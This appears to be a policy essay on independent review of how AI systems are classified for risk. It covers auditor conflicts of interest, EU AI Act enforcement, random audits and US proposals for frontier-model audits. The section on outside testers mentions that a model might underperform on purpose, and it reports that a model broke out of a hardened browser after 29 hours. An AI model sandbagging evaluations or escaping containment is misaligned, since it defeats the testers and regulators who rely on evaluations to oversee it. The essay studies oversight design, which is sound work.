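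Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, like the French firms with 49 employees. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

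Some auditing firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the arrangement and not just from which firms took part. But the researchers changed the assignment, payment and checks together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much random assignment would achieve alone.

AI classification is harder to check than smoke emissions because qualified reviewers can honestly disagree about a system's tier. To detect bias, a regulator would have to compare many of an assessor's classifications with a second reviewer's and see whether the assessor's nearly always favour the client when the two disagree.

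The EU has adopted part of the Gujarat remedy. For high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need a third-party assessment, the Commission has notified bodies do the assessment on its behalf, and it can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but it loses much of its power to reward a lenient one if the Commission chooses the body. The assessment begins only after the provider has accepted that its system is high-risk, so it doesn't correct a classification that is too low.

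### Drawing products by lot

Unlike the other designs, random audits cover providers that never ask for a ruling or attract a complaint, so they can also show how common misclassification is.

A high chance of audit can change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption*, an experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, Olken (2007) found that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending by eight percentage points. The villages knew about the audits in advance. An AI authority could not examine every product, and auditing only a sample would probably have a smaller effect.

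Article 80 seems to leave little room for random evaluations, because the authority needs a reason to open one. But the authority may perform "appropriate checks", so it could request a random sample of 100 written assessments made under the filter and open full evaluations only where the reasoning looks weak. A second sample, drawn from software that vendors advertise to recruiters or schools, would cover products that are not in the register.

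### What outside testers can settle about a frontier model

When a classification depends on a model's capabilities, an outside tester can prove that the model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once under conditions that others can check. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to break out of a hardened browser, so a tester who stopped each attempt after ten hours would have recorded that it couldn't. The tester might also have weaker tools than the developer, or a version of the model with its safeguards on, and the model might underperform on purpose.

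Testers working on the same model can also reach different results, as Irregular and OpenAI's own experts did with Astra. Testing also cannot establish what a threshold means. In the dispute over the July break-in, more hacking tasks would not have defined "hardened" or "novel". Someone has to define such terms before the test, because an independent score gives little protection if the developer defines them after seeing the results. Testers also see only the models that the developer gives them.

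The EU's AI Office can avoid some of these limits. Since August 2026, it has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough. It must consult the board of member state representatives before an evaluation. It can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand safeguards regardless of the level the provider assigned the model under its own framework.

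Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Even if the whole unit worked on the replies, it would have about one person per company. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

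### American plans for outside checks

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits can reveal about a capability level depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework could find OpenAI's February decision on GPT-5.3-Codex compliant or not, depending on how they read one column of a table. An auditor who can also say that a threshold is too vague to apply would be more useful.

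Congress is considering several competing ideas. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September for a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

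The missing licence matters because of what happened in Gujarat. If anyone can call themselves an evaluator and the developer chooses among them, a strict evaluator may lose business to a lenient one. But few organisations can test a frontier model well, and a slow licensing process could shut out new ones or favour those with ties to the big laboratories. A regulator could leave entry fairly open and still assign the evaluators itself, which would address the conflict of interest more directly than a licence.

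Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. Inside evaluators could see unreleased models and ask when the company decided how to interpret a threshold, which outside testers can rarely do. They could also grow close to the people they check, so it would help to rotate them and pay them from public funds. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Large laboratories could indeed absorb its costs more easily than small rivals, though a rule limited to the most capable models would spare most small companies.

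### Cost, delay, expertise and secrets

Reviewing every classification would be expensive. Suppose an official needs 40 hours to review one product and works 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing one product from each of the 74,250 AI developers in the Commission's estimate would take about 1,860 officials. Reviewing one from each of the 1,485 companies that the Commission expected to use the filter would take about 37. If a fifth of those products were borderline and only those were reviewed, seven or eight officials would be enough for the whole EU.

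Delay is a fair objection to requiring rulings before release, since a vendor that updates its software every month can't wait 60 days each time. Lawmakers could let the product launch if the regulator misses its deadline, and require a new ruling only when the software's purpose or its role in the decision changes. Review after release avoids the delay, but any mistake harms rejected applicants in the meantime.

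Companies also worry about their secrets. The AI Act already requires authorities and notified bodies to protect confidential information, request only what they strictly need and delete it afterwards. That should be enough for a recruitment tool. A frontier model is more sensitive because anyone who steals it also gains its dangerous abilities, so testers may have to work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection.

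Of these problems, the shortage of experts is the hardest to solve with money, so it makes sense to reserve experts for borderline cases. It is difficult to decide who should pick those cases. If the provider decides, as in South Korea, a company that wants a low tier will judge that its own case is clear and so avoid expert review.

The rule could instead require an outside review based on signs that anyone can check. One sign might be that a provider claims the filter for software that handles job applications, and another that a competitor has registered a similar product as high-risk. For a frontier model, the sign could be a score close to the company's own threshold. Astra scored 0.528 on one biology test against a threshold of 0.6, so a rule covering scores within 15% of the threshold would have required an outside review of that result.
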